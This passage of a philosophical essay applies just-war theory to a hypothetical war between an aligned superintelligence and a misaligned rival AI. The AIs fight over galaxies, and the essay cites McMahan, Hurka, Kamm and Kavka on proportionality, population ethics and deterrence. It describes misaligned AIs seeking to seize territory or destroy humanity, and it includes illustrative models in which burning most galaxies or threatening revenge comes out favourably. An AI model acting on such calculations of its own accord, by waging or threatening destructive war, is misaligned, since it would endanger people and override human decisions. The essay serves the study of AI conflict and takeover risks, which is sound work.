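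The error appears smaller, but still serious, on Millidge's own figures for telescopes. He calculates that seeing a one-kilometre object in Andromeda would take a telescope about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The same law of optics limits how tightly a laser can focus, so hitting a target 300 kilometres wide would take an array about 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. That is about 10,000 times wider than Millidge supposes.

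This makes long-range attack harder, so it strengthens his conclusion. But the review also objects to Millidge's suggestion of sheltering important machinery behind a black hole, which weakens the defence. A black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus a beam on whatever is behind it. The review says the core conclusion may hold even though several of the steps towards it do not.

Commenters on Wiblin's video suggest that an attacker might find a way to hide its projectiles, or might overwhelm the defences with numbers if it had a billion-year head start. They also suggest that it might send one end of a wormhole ahead and bring an army through, although a defender could use wormholes to move its forces too. One commenter compares the analysis to early ideas about powered flight, when people expected aircraft to be as stable as boats and were surprised that they needed constant,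 skilled piloting.

Nobody can rule out unknown physics, but the worry about unequal strength is easier to assess. Millidge assumes that the two sides are within a factor of ten of each other, and two AIs that left Earth at around the same time would probably not be a billion years apart. Even the three-to-one division of space in the Elara-3 story is within his range. But a lead of a few years might be decisive while both sides were still growing quickly.

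A civilisation also loses something by defending itself, even if it is never attacked. Minds think faster when their parts are close together, and Dyson spheres use a star's energy more efficiently than scattered habitats do, so a civilisation that disperses for safety gives up some speed and efficiency. If the most productive structures are too large to dodge attacks, staying safe could mean giving up much of the galaxy's value.

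Millidge leaves out espionage, diplomacy, attempts to change the other side's values, and hacking, though he expects hacking to favour defenders in the long run because modern cryptography does. If vacuum decay is possible, the defensive advantages he describes would not protect anyone from it, and an attacker that could not conquer a single galaxy might still be able to destroy all of them.

### From Earth to the far galaxies

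The defender's advantage depends on distance and preparation, so the chance of success changes as the two sides spread out. The table gives rough judgements, which partly extend Millidge's analysis to situations he does not discuss. Here, containing a rival means keeping it out of territory it does not already hold.

| Where the two sides are | Conquering the rival | Containing it | Stopping what it does |
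|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and the solar system | Possibly good for the stronger side | Good until its first probes escape | Good while its computers are in known places |
| The same galaxy | Uncertain, with a slight advantage to the defender | Fair around fortified stars | Fair against fixed sites, poor against mobile ones |
| Different galaxies | Very poor if the rival is prepared | Good for defended galaxies, poor for empty ones | Poor |

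On Earth, data centres, power stations and cities are easy to find, and missiles can reach them within an hour. A side with more weapons or computing power might win outright, although the misaligned AIs in the Elara-3 story put their own chance of winning at only 10 per cent.

Success means something different for each side. A misaligned AI could succeed if one copy of it survived in a bunker with enough machines to rebuild, whereas an aligned AI would have failed if it destroyed its rival but lost most of humanity. The aligned side's chance of success may therefore be much lower than its chance of defeating the enemy.

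Containing a rival would be easiest at this stage, because there would be few places from which it could launch anything into space. If even one self-replicating probe escaped, containment could fail. This gives an aligned AI a reason to act early, although the limits on preventive war still apply.

People would remain exposed even after settling several planets, since planets follow predictable orbits. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups of its civilisation in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. These backups would improve people's chances of survival without an attack on anyone, and a superintelligence might place them much sooner.

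Within one galaxy, lasers become far more dangerous. If the two sides are ten light years apart, the attacker's information about a target's position would be only 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. The habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would be about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position, less than twice the distance to the Moon. The area to search would be about 60 billion times smaller than in an attack from Andromeda. The defender would also have less warning of projectiles and find them harder to pick out among the dust and traffic. Millidge still thinks the defender would have a small advantage at this scale if it disperses. He expects any wars over a galaxy to come early, when rival settlers reach it at about the same time.

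Conquest between galaxies would probably fail unless the rival was young or had concentrated its industry around a few stars. Containment is much more likely to succeed, because the aligned side could rely on its own defences and leave the rival to spend the resources needed to attack. Those defences would not protect galaxies that neither side had reached, so the aligned side would have to reach them first or agree with the rival on how to divide them.

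Stopping what a rival does inside its own galaxy would be nearly as hard as conquering that galaxy. The first strike might destroy many fixed computers, but the rival could move its work to habitats much harder to hit. Suppose an attack had one chance in a thousand of freeing a trillion suffering minds. It would free a billion on average, so by Hurka's reasoning it would be disproportionate if it killed more than a billion bystanders. It might also kill many of the minds it was meant to free.

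### Five million years without news

If the aligned side fired its lasers from the Milky Way at Andromeda, the beams would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and light from the damage would take another 2.5 million years to return. The aligned side would not know for five million years whether its first shot had won the war. Millidge expects it to keep firing blindly in the meantime.

The success criterion would be very difficult to apply during the war. Leaders are supposed to stop once they have achieved their aim or no longer have a reasonable chance of achieving it. If the rival in Andromeda surrendered on the day the first beams arrived, its message would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way. Beams already in transit by then would keep hitting Andromeda for another 2.5 million years.

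An attacker could avoid some of this by firing once and waiting five million years for the result, but the rival would have all that time to disperse and strike back. The attacker could instead use projectiles that steered away if they detected a surrender signal on approach, but the defender could see them coming and push them off course.

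## Which losses count when judging proportionality?

Beams that kept hitting Andromeda after a surrender could destroy warships, the homes of conscious minds, and stars that nobody had visited. Judging whether such a war is proportionate requires deciding which of these losses count and how much, which benefits count in the war's favour, and what to compare the war with.

### Harm to attackers and harm to bystanders

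In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits the harm you may do to someone who is liable to some harm. If the only way to stop a man from viciously pinching you is to kill him, you have to put up with the pinching. Wide proportionality limits the harm you may do to people who are not liable to any harm. If you could stop a murderer only by also killing five bystanders, you would have to let him kill you.

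The same act can fail both tests. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young men who had asked him for money on a New York subway train. McMahan thinks Goetz did them far more harm than any threat from them could justify, and also put the other passengers at excessive risk.

McMahan holds that an act that is disproportionate in the wide sense is always wrong, but one that is disproportionate only in the narrow sense may still be permissible, because the excess harm might be the lesser evil. For example, an AI with little responsibility for a threat to a million people might be liable to lose half its computers. If only destroying all of them would save those people, the aligned side might justify destroying the other half as the lesser evil. McMahan calls this a combined justification.

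The just-war tradition and the law of war deal almost entirely with wide proportionality, because they assume that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers at any time. That leaves two gaps in a war between superintelligences, where the enemy might consist of billions of minds and much of the damage might be to matter that belongs to nobody.

### Which benefits count

Some just-war theorists, such as James Turner Johnson, weigh all the good a war does against all the harm. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka thinks this counts too many goods. The Second World War ended the Depression, but a government could not defend an otherwise disproportionate war by saying it would end a recession. Nor could it cite new technologies the war might produce, or the enjoyment of soldiers bored with training.

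Hurka counts only the goods contained in a war's just causes, which he divides into two groups. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify war by itself. Contributing causes, mainly disarming an aggressor, deterring others and ending lesser abuses, count only when a sufficient cause is present. Hurka thinks most people would have rejected a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. Once the Taliban had sheltered terrorists who attacked the United States, ending that repression counted in the war's favour.

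The sufficient cause must also be serious. Otherwise a government could use the wrongful imprisonment of one of its citizens as an excuse to disarm a whole country.

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka tentatively also counts goods that result from achieving the just cause. If Iraq had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil, freeing both countries would have prevented much economic harm, and that benefit would have counted. He excludes benefits that come only from the means of fighting. The coalition against Iraq brought Arab and Western states together and seemed for a time to help the Israeli–Palestinian peace process, but that could not have justified bombing Iraq.

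Hurka sets no time limit on benefits. If defending a country today would keep its citizens free in a hundred years, their freedom counts. He also puts almost no limits on the types of harm that count. If a war prevents great art from being created, that loss counts against the war, even though great art inspired by a war doesn't count in its favor.

### Benefits outside the just cause

McMahan once took a stricter view than Hurka's. He argued that if a good cannot justify killing by itself, it makes no sense for it to help justify killing. He now thinks this argument holds only for narrow proportionality, because people cannot be liable to harm for the sake of a benefit if they are not responsible for its absence.

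McMahan agrees with Hurka that some benefits carry no weight against some harms. If America's entry into the Second World War had made some Americans poorer and others much richer, McMahan thinks the gains could have outweighed the losses. It does not follow that those gains could have outweighed the deaths of bystanders.

The philosopher Frances Kamm would count benefits outside the just cause under certain conditions. Suppose a just cause could justify killing at most 100 civilians as a side effect, but achieving it would kill 110. The war would also save 200 other civilians. Kamm is inclined to allow the war, provided that saving the 200 is not its aim. But if the army could win while killing only 100, she would not let it kill ten more to save the 200.

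McMahan agrees that those ten deaths would be harder to justify, because they would have become a means of saving other people, but he thinks that saving 200 lives might still justify them. Hurka (2014) disagrees with Kamm on a different point in *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War*. He thinks that disarming an aggressor or deterring others can justify some harm beyond what the original just cause requires.

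### Are extra galaxies a benefit or a windfall?

These tests give fairly clear answers about galaxies, even though the philosophers weren't writing about them. If a misaligned AI invades galaxies where people live, recovering those galaxies is part of the just cause. If it tries to exterminate humanity, everything humanity would later have done with its own galaxies also counts, because that future depends on stopping the attack.

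It is harder to justify counting the galaxies that the AI held lawfully as a benefit of the war. Suppose the AI attacks Earth and the aligned side destroys it, leaving a billion galaxies without an owner. People could then fill those galaxies with happy lives, but only because the war removed their owner. On Hurka's account, this looks like a windfall that doesn't count towards proportionality, much like a war's ending a recession. Similarly, he counts preventing an oil shortage if the shortage comes from aggression, but not if a country has merely exercised its legal right to stop exporting its own oil.

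Taking some of the AI's galaxies might still be a legitimate way to disarm it. The benefit that counts would then be safety from another attack, and taking a few dead galaxies might provide as much safety as taking a few fertile ones.

Kamm's view would allow the aligned side to count some of the windfall, as long as it did not fight longer or kill anyone else to get it. That restriction seems wise because, without it, any war that began with a just cause could turn into a war of conquest, with the value of capturing another galaxy always outweighing the next few deaths.

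Hurka's view has an awkward result. If the aligned side burned ten galaxies in the war and captured ten others, it might have to count the ten it burned as a loss and ignore the ten it captured. Counting this way makes war harder to justify, which may be a reasonable precaution when each side has so much to gain from conquest.

### What should the war be compared with?

A war that kills 10,000 civilians can save lives overall if the dictator it removes would have killed 100,000. The harm a war does therefore depends on what would have happened without it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, writing about the 1991 Gulf War, proposed comparing a war with what the state would most likely have done instead.

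McMahan has what seems to be a decisive objection to comparing a war with what the state would otherwise have done. If a state would commit genocide unless it went to war, almost any war would be proportionate, however many people the war killed. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, argues that the comparison therefore needs a moral qualifier. Hurka supplies one by comparing the war with the least beneficial thing the state could permissibly have done.

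The choice between Kavka's and Hurka's comparisons could easily decide whether a cosmic war looks acceptable. Suppose the war would destroy 4 billion galaxies. If the aligned AI does not fight, it will race its rival for territory and burn 6 billion galaxies as fuel for its own probes, though it could instead expand slowly and burn 1 billion. Under Kavka's comparison, the war saves 2 billion galaxies relative to racing. If racing would be wrong, and slow expansion is the least beneficial permissible choice, then under Hurka's comparison the war destroys 3 billion more galaxies than slow expansion would.

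The assumption that a side will behave as it morally should applies only to the side deciding whether to fight. If it also applied to the rival, there would be no threat, and no defensive war could ever do any good.

McMahan finds a problem with Hurka's proposal too. A state at peace might permissibly collect debts from poor countries. On Hurka's account, distracting the state from doing so could count in a war's favor, and it seems odd for this to help justify killing bystanders. McMahan prefers to compare the harm the war causes with the harm it prevents, leaving out whatever else the state might have done.

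In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan says that recent work by Ben Bronner has convinced him that there is probably no single formula for deciding which losses count. One difficulty is that an outcome can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two fleets are about to burn the same star, and either would do so alone. Comparing what happens with and without each fleet would leave neither responsible for the loss, because the other would have burned the star anyway.

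A losing AI might burn its own galaxies to stop anyone else from having them, and the aligned side could say that this was the rival's fault. Hurka shows that if people accepted this excuse without limit, NATO could have fought back after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and blamed Moscow for any nuclear war that followed.

Hurka considers a compromise that discounts harm when the victims themselves made the wrongful choice, or when the enemy's choice affects only how much harm our own act does, as when a government fails to repair bombed water plants. The harm from an enemy's nuclear response would count in full under this compromise, because the response starts a new chain of harm. The loss of galaxies that a losing AI burned in revenge would count in full for the same reason. Hurka does not settle on this or any other view.

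### Does a burnt star cost anyone anything?

War also uses up resources that could have done good elsewhere. Just-war theorists have mostly ignored the value of that lost alternative, called an opportunity cost, and Oberman (2017) argues in *War and poverty* that ignoring it leads to absurd results.

He imagines a country that has to import food to prevent a famine. A neighbour then invades a worthless strip of its land. Recovering the land with old weapons would kill a thousand people, which is too many. The ministers suggest buying new weapons that would win the war with few casualties but leave no money for food, so a million people would starve. If only deaths in the fighting count, the second plan is better.

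Oberman concludes that an opportunity cost counts against a war only when the war makes a state fail in a duty. His second country could either recover its territory or buy everyone in the world a new television. Its failure to buy the televisions does not count against the war, because nobody was owed one.

By that test, recent wars look expensive. The best poverty programmes can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, and the United States spent $806 billion on the Iraq war by 2009. At that rate, the money would have saved at least 200 million lives, although the cheapest opportunities would have run out long before that number was reached. Some pacifists argue that costs like these rule out almost any war a state might fight today.

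McMahan thinks opportunity costs can make a war wrong, but he keeps them separate from proportionality. In his example, a state could spend its money on a humanitarian war that would save 10,000 people or on wiping out a disease that would kill 100,000. The war might be proportionate and necessary but still wrong, because the state ought to fight the disease instead. He would add a new principle to just-war theory to cover such cases.

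An aligned superintelligence would face a choice like the one in the famine if it powered its weapons with energy that people needed to stay alive. Burning a distant, empty galaxy would be more like failing to buy televisions, since nobody alive would go without anything they needed.

But Oberman also argues that people who choose to make a sacrifice can be obliged to do the most good they can with it. He imagines someone escaping a burning building who could carry out either a baby or a caged parrot. The risk is great enough that there is no duty to save either, but it would be wrong to accept the risk and save the parrot. An aligned AI might likewise have no duty to give up a galaxy to free a billion suffering minds in Andromeda. But if it was willing to give up that much, and could relieve a trillion minds elsewhere without fighting, it should probably help the trillion.

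### Lives that would never begin

The largest possible loss is the lives that people could have lived in the burnt galaxies. Whether it counts depends on a disputed question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value outcomes that differ in who exists.

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. The total view therefore counts a person who never exists because a galaxy was destroyed as a loss, like a person who dies. If each star could support 10 billion people, as Bostrom supposed, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could support a billion trillion people at once, which is 125 billion times the present population of Earth.

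On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. McMahan's account of harm in proportionality judgements has this form, because an act harms you if it is worse for you than if nobody had done it. Burning an empty galaxy therefore seems to harm nobody, since people who never exist are not worse off. But McMahan was discussing soldiers and civilians, and does not draw this conclusion.

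The person-affecting view does not count the stars that distant generations would lose in a long war, even though there will be future generations in any case. The war would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few centuries everyone born would be someone who would not have existed without it. Such a person could not say that the war had made her worse off, even though she inherited fewer stars. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

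People alive today would be an exception if an aligned AI cured ageing, since they might live long enough for distant stars to become useful to them. But 20 billion galaxies are in reach, more than two for each of these people, so the war would have to use up nearly everything before it harmed them much.

Both views have implications that are hard to accept. If only people who exist can suffer a loss, a generation would do nothing wrong by destroying every galaxy but its own for entertainment. If all possible lives count as much as actual ones, the deaths of everyone on Earth would be a small loss compared with the gain of a single extra galaxy, provided that the killers could fill it with happy people.

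The rights in just-war theory offer a way to avoid the second conclusion without accepting the first. People who exist have a right not to be killed, but people who might exist have no right to be created. An aligned AI could therefore treat an empty galaxy as valuable and still give a killing far more weight than a life that never begins. Hurka's remark about art fits this approach, since a symphony that a war prevents also counts against the war. The approach leaves open how much more weight a killing should have, and with numbers this large the answer could change almost any verdict.

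The total view also supports war less than people might expect. Under Hurka's limits, the possible lives lost when galaxies are burnt would count against war, but the possible lives gained by capturing galaxies would often be a windfall that does not count in its favour. Possible lives would count strongly in favour of war mainly when the rival threatened to end humanity, because those lives would then depend on achieving the just cause.

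The loss also depends on what the rival would have done with the resources. On the total view, burning a galaxy that would otherwise have become paperclips loses very little. If the galaxy would have held minds in torment, burning it before they existed would prevent an enormous harm. Many people who see no reason to create happy lives would agree about the second case, because they see a strong reason not to create miserable ones.

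### An enemy with billions of copies

A superintelligence could run billions of copies of itself, while human armies have millions of soldiers at most. If the copies have moral standing, destroying them all might be the greatest harm of the war.

In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, McMahan imagines a thousand killers who come after one innocent woman in quick succession. She will survive only if she kills them all. If they are all fully to blame, most people would probably say she may kill them. McMahan then supposes that each is only slightly responsible, like a careful driver who loses control of his car. He thinks it would be wrong to kill a thousand such people, or even a hundred, to save one person.

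This is hard to explain. If each driver would be liable if he were the only one, the presence of the others should not restore his rights. Kamm compares the victim with each attacker in turn, and on that method the total never matters. Rodin accepts that every attacker is liable but thinks that so many deaths can create a duty to choose the lesser evil and let the victim die.

McMahan proposes a third kind of proportionality, proportionality in the aggregate, which depends on both how many attackers would die and how responsible they are. In the Falklands War, his example, British forces killed about 650 Argentine servicemen to keep islands with 1,800 inhabitants, and perhaps that was proportionate. If victory had required another 100,000 deaths, he thinks it would have been wrong to kill any of them. His proposal fits most people's intuitions better than Kamm's method does, but it relies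 on those intuitions and gives no formula for the limit.

Copies of one AI would probably be about equally responsible, since they would share the same training and goals. Suppose that they bear only a little responsibility, and that 10 billion of them are trying to kill all 8 billion people on Earth. Destroying them would mean killing little more than one attacker for each person saved, which seems clearly proportionate. With 10 trillion copies, it would mean killing 1,250 for each person, more than in the case where McMahan thinks killing the attackers would be wrong. If the copies only wanted more than their share of empty galaxies, the number that could proportionately be destroyed would be far lower.

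These figures count every copy as a separate individual. That seems right for copies that have lived apart for a century, but less so for copies that share all their memories every second. Losing one of those might be more like losing a few brain cells than a death. An aligned AI might also be able to store the enemy's minds before destroying their computers, and a mind that can be safely restarted after the war has lost time but not its life.

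If the woman has only 999 bullets, shooting achieves nothing, because the last killer will murder her anyway. On McMahan's account, she then wrongs everyone she shoots. An AI that can rebuild itself from one surviving copy creates the same problem. Destroying all but one of its copies in a war, and achieving nothing else, would wrong every copy destroyed, assuming the copies had moral standing.

If the limit depends on the number of deaths, the rival could copy itself until nobody may attack it. McMahan considers a human version, in which an aggressor drafts so many conscripts that it would be wrong to fight them all, and says we have to accept this. His answer is harder to accept for an AI, which could create a trillion soldiers in an afternoon. But a copy that remembers deciding to multiply for this purpose is more like a civilian who chooses to stand in front of a missile site than like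 a conscript. Hurka suggests that the deaths of such voluntary shields count for less, because they have taken on some of the responsibility.

The rival's computers might also hold minds that have no part in the war, such as simulated people or captured digital humans. Wide proportionality protects them as bystanders. International law requires an attacker to consider civilians even when the enemy has hidden among them, but American forces fighting in the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah in 2003 blamed civilian deaths on the Iraqi soldiers who had retreated there. Hurka finds no decisive argument for either side.

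If the rival was torturing these minds and would never stop, an attack that killed them might not be worse for them than leaving them alone. In that case, on McMahan's account, the attack would do them no harm that needed to be outweighed. If they were living lives they valued, their deaths would count heavily against the attack. It might be impermissible to attack a rival that kept a trillion such minds beside each of its weapons, unless the rival threatened far more lives than that.

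## Can destroying vast resources ever be proportionate?

If empty galaxies have value, a war that ruined billions of them would be proportionate only if it achieved an enormous good. The most obvious candidate is the value of the galaxies the winner would keep from its rival. Whether that is enough depends on how much the war would destroy, who would probably win, what the rival would do with its share, and what the two sides could have agreed on instead.

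### Comparing war with a settlement

The simple model below does not come from any published work, and its numbers are only illustrative. Cosmic resources are worth 1 if the aligned side uses them all well, and u if its rival uses them all. The value of u is 0 if the rival makes paperclips, positive if its projects have some value by human standards, and negative if it creates suffering.

- A settlement gives the aligned side a share s and leaves the rest to its rival. Peace is then worth s + (1 − s)u.
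- A war destroys a fraction d of everything. The winner takes what remains, and the aligned side wins with probability p. War is then worth (1 − d)(p + (1 − p)u) on average.

Suppose the aligned side would get 25 per cent under the settlement, as in the Elara-3 story, and has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The table shows how much the war could destroy before the settlement became the better choice.

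| The rival's use of resources | u | War is better if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as humanity's | 0.5 | 22% |
| A tenth as good | 0.1 | 49% |
| Worthless | 0 | 58% |
| Mildly harmful | −0.1 | 69% |
| A third as bad as humanity's is good | −1/3 | 100% |

The settlement with a paperclip maximiser would leave the aligned side 5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. A war that destroyed half of the reachable galaxies would leave 10 billion, and a 60 per cent chance of winning those is worth 6 billion on average. The war would therefore have the higher expected value, even though it would destroy twice as many galaxies as the settlement would give the aligned side. The two options are equal when the war destroys about 58 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

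If the rival's projects are a tenth as good as humanity's, its 15 billion galaxies are worth as much as 1.5 billion human ones. The settlement keeps all of that value and a war would destroy some of it, so the limit falls to 49 per cent. If the rival's galaxies instead do a tenth as much harm as human ones do good, the settlement is worth only as much as 3.5 billion human galaxies. Destruction then does some good, because a destroyed galaxy cannot hold suffering minds, and the limit rises to 69 per cent.

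The settlement gives the rival three times as many galaxies as the aligned side. If each of the rival's galaxies does more than a third as much harm as a human galaxy does good, the settlement is worse than an empty universe, and even a war that destroyed everything would be better. A less destructive war would usually be better still, because the aligned side might win and use what was left. But if u is below −1.5, the expected harm from a 40 per cent chance of defeat outweighs the expected good from victory, so the aligned side should hope the war destroys as much as possible.

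These figures assume that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. If value grows with the square root of resources, a quarter of the galaxies are worth half as much as all of them. War against a paperclip maximiser would then be better than the settlement only if it destroyed less than 31 per cent of them. If value grows with the cube root, so that eight times as many galaxies are only twice as good, the settlement is better even if the war would destroy nothing.

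There is some reason to think that value levels off. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, compares human extinction with a failure to settle a second planet. Either might deprive the same number of possible people of life, but most of us think extinction would be far worse. His explanation is that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take much of the meaning out of the lives of people who knew it was coming. A civilisation with 5 billion galaxies has already secured its culture and future, so another 15 billion would add only more lives. McMahan still argues that we have a moral reason to create people whose lives would be worth living, but he leaves open how strong that reason is.

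The results also depend heavily on the odds. If the aligned side's chance of winning drops from 60 per cent to 40, the limit against a paperclip maximiser falls from 58 per cent to 37.5. In a preface written after the invasion of Iraq, Walzer argues that a cost-benefit calculation could have favoured that war only on an optimistic view of its costs. He thinks it is morally wrong for leaders to be so optimistic when other people bear the risk. An aligned AI should therefore use pessimistic estimates of both its chance of winning and the destruction.

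### What the model leaves out

Hurka treats last resort as a comparative version of proportionality, because it compares the net effects of war with those of each alternative, including a settlement. The simpler version of proportionality compares war only with doing nothing. If doing nothing would let a paperclip maximiser take the whole universe, s and u are both 0, and a war with any chance of saving a single galaxy would pass. A test that lenient is not much use, so the judgement has to depend mostly on the comparison with a settlement.

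For the same reason, it matters whether 25 per cent was the best deal available. If the aligned side could have had half the galaxies by agreement, a war against a paperclip maximiser would be better only if it destroyed less than 17 per cent of them. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, both sides should prefer a deal that gives the aligned side about half. So a war that looks worthwhile compared with a bad settlement can still be a terrible mistake if the rival would have accepted a better one.

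The model also leaves out deaths. Its result is the same whether the ruined galaxies are empty or hold a trillion people each, and it counts defeat only as lost territory, though defeat might mean the end of humanity. A settlement that both sides keep avoids that risk. If the aligned side fights with a 60 per cent chance of winning, it may be taking a 40 per cent chance of extinction to gain galaxies that nobody needs yet.

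The model also ignores rights. It counts every galaxy the aligned side captures as a gain, even if the rival had a right to it, but many of those gains would not count on Hurka's account of relevant goods. It also treats a galaxy the aligned side burns as no worse than one its rival wastes, whereas most people think destroying a place is worse than failing to save it, at least when people live there. Each of these omissions makes the model too favourable to war, so 58 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a permitted level.

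### Destroying galaxies to deny them

In the model, both sides fight to gain resources. But an aligned AI might be able to ruin a galaxy that it could not capture, so that its rival could not use it either.

Ruining galaxies would achieve nothing against a paperclip maximiser, because a ruined galaxy and a galaxy full of paperclips are equally worthless to humans. The maximiser has no reason to ruin humanity's galaxies either, because a galaxy without paperclips is worth the same to it whether that galaxy is a wasteland or full of happy people. If both sides understood this, neither would destroy anything out of spite.

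If a rival was building torture chambers, ruining its galaxy would prevent real harm. But if the aligned side had to use up two of its own galaxies to ruin one that the rival had fortified, the rival's galaxy would have to do more than twice as much harm as a human galaxy does good for the attack to be worthwhile. Ruining an undefended galaxy might take almost no resources, but an AI that could reach one could often settle it instead, which would keep the rival out and create something good.

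There is also a military reason to deny a rival resources. Even a paperclip maximiser might use a galaxy to build weapons, so ruining the galaxy could make its opponents safer. This argument needs good evidence of an attack, since otherwise it would justify destroying anything a rival might ever find useful.

In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, the futurist Sandberg imagines a civilisation of radical negative utilitarians, who care far more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. He thinks they would make very bad neighbours, because they might want to take resources away from a civilisation that caused pain, even if it insisted that it was making things better on average.

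The negative utilitarians could easily attack a neighbouring human civilisation. If a galaxy held a trillion happy people and a million miserable ones, most humans would put u close to 1, but the negative utilitarians would put it below zero. A rule that let anyone burn galaxies they considered harmful would therefore put almost every inhabited galaxy at risk. A safer rule would allow this only to stop severe suffering that the victims themselves would want to end.

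Permission to destroy resources in order to stop suffering should also cover only suffering that has begun. Walzer argues that war must respond to the evil a regime is doing, not the evil it is capable of or has done before. By that standard, an aligned AI could not burn an empty galaxy merely because its rival might one day build torture chambers there. This will frustrate someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, because an empty galaxy is much easier to burn and contains no victims who would die.

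Vacuum decay would be the most extreme form of denial. The decay would spread at the speed of light, so if it started near Earth it could eventually consume every galaxy that a civilisation from Earth could reach, which is everything two AIs from Earth would be fighting over. Sandberg points out that it could not destroy the whole universe, because the most distant regions are moving away too fast for it to reach them.

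### Better dead than red?

The closest human precedent is the Cold War argument over whether nuclear war could be a proportionate response to Soviet conquest. "Better dead than red" was the slogan of people who thought it could.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny examines the slogan in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He accepts that some people might prefer dying in a nuclear attack to living under Soviet rule, but doubts that many would. The people of Warsaw were already living under the kind of rule the West feared. Kenny says nobody could believe that, even in the worst days of martial law, they wanted the West to end their suffering by dropping a nuclear bomb on them.

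Kenny's question is worth asking about any inhabited galaxy that an aligned AI considers burning. People with bearable lives would almost certainly want to keep living even if they had lost their independence, while minds in constant agony might not.

Some defenders of nuclear weapons proposed a limited attack on military and economic targets. Kenny supposes that such an attack would kill 20 million people. Many more died in the war against Hitler, which most people consider just, so defenders of the attack could say that 20 million deaths would be proportionate to stopping another totalitarian power.

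Kenny thinks this reasoning is badly confused. Hitler's armies, police and jailers caused most of the deaths in that war, so the death toll does not show how many people the Allies could justly have killed. Few people would now defend all the killing the Allies did. And the Soviet Union, unlike Germany, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An aggressor is mainly responsible for the people it kills in retaliation, but Kenny holds that a government also bears some responsibility if it foresees that response and attacks anyway.

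The same confusion could arise over galaxies. Even if a misaligned AI would waste 15 billion of them, that does not entitle the aligned side to destroy up to 15 billion to stop it, particularly if people live in the galaxies destroyed in the war.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States reached a stricter conclusion in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter that rejects nuclear war. The bishops adopted it by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. They affirmed that every nation has a right and a duty to defend itself, but warned that even a defensive response can be disproportionate. They could see no situation in which it would be right to start a nuclear war, however small, and they doubted that such a war would stay limited. They also held that intentionally killing innocent civilians is always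 wrong, even to save people we love.

A war would break that rule if it deliberately destroyed inhabited galaxies, whatever the rival was going to do with them. Destroying only empty galaxies would not break the rule, although it might still be disproportionate.

McMahan argues that nuclear war would have been worse than Soviet rule for most people alive at the time, since most would have found life under Soviet rule worth living. But his main concern is future generations, whom nuclear war might prevent from existing at all. He thinks it is much more important that they exist than that they live free of Soviet rule, partly because he did not expect that rule to last forever (the Soviet Union collapsed five years later).

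McMahan also answers the argument that people who would risk their own lives for their country should be willing to risk nuclear war for it. A soldier usually accepts the risk of death on the assumption that other people will survive and carry on, but nobody can assume that when everyone's lives are at risk.

These arguments count strongly against a war for a larger share of the universe. People who accepted the Elara-3 settlement would survive and govern themselves, with 5 billion galaxies to grow into. If most people should prefer Soviet rule to a nuclear war, they should surely prefer that settlement to a war that might end humanity.

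The precedent is less helpful if the rival wants to rule people. A superintelligence might never grow old, lose an election or run out of money, so its rule could last as long as the stars do. McMahan's conclusion also depends on future people having lives worth living. If the rival would keep them in permanent misery, it would no longer be better that they existed.

### Which disaster to avoid

A settlement can also fail, because the rival might use the peace to grow stronger and then take most of the galaxies anyway. An aligned AI might therefore have to choose between two risks, as the superpowers did. The invented numbers below illustrate such a choice.

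| | Humanity destroyed | Rival takes most galaxies | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Hold back | 5% | 22% | 27% |

Gregory Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle favours the option with the lowest chance of any disaster, which here is fighting. Kavka used it to defend nuclear deterrence over unilateral disarmament, though he accepted that deterrence was more likely to lead to nuclear war, the worse of the two disasters.

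McMahan would instead choose the option that makes the worst disaster less likely, unless it raises the chance of the lesser disaster by a significantly larger amount. Holding back cuts the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of losing most of the galaxies by 17, so he would probably hold back.

Kavka meant his principle for people who can rank the disasters and their probabilities but cannot put reliable numbers on them. McMahan seems right to reply that people in that position may be unable to tell which policy has the lower total risk. Kavka's principle also treats two disasters alike even when one is much worse. This is a problem when applying it to galaxies, because losing everyone would be much worse than losing most of the galaxies.

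### Threatening to burn everything

An aligned AI that never wants to ruin a galaxy might still threaten to ruin one to deter an attack. The threat could work well against a paperclip maximiser, which needs the galaxies to make paperclips.

Suppose that without the threat there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will attack and take humanity's 5 billion galaxies, an average loss of 2.5 billion. With the threat, the chance of an attack falls to 1 per cent, but if it comes, the aligned side will lose its galaxies and destroy 10 billion more in revenge. The average loss is then 150 million.

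The burning would still be pointless, because the attack would already have succeeded. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a nation in the same position. It can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely threatening to retaliate, since spies would discover a bluff. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation could be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention would probably prevent the attack, even though actually retaliating would be wrong.

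He then argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form that intention, a predicament he calls "the prison of virtue". Nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they will have conclusive reasons not to do, and the agent would know that it would have such reasons not to retaliate when the time came.

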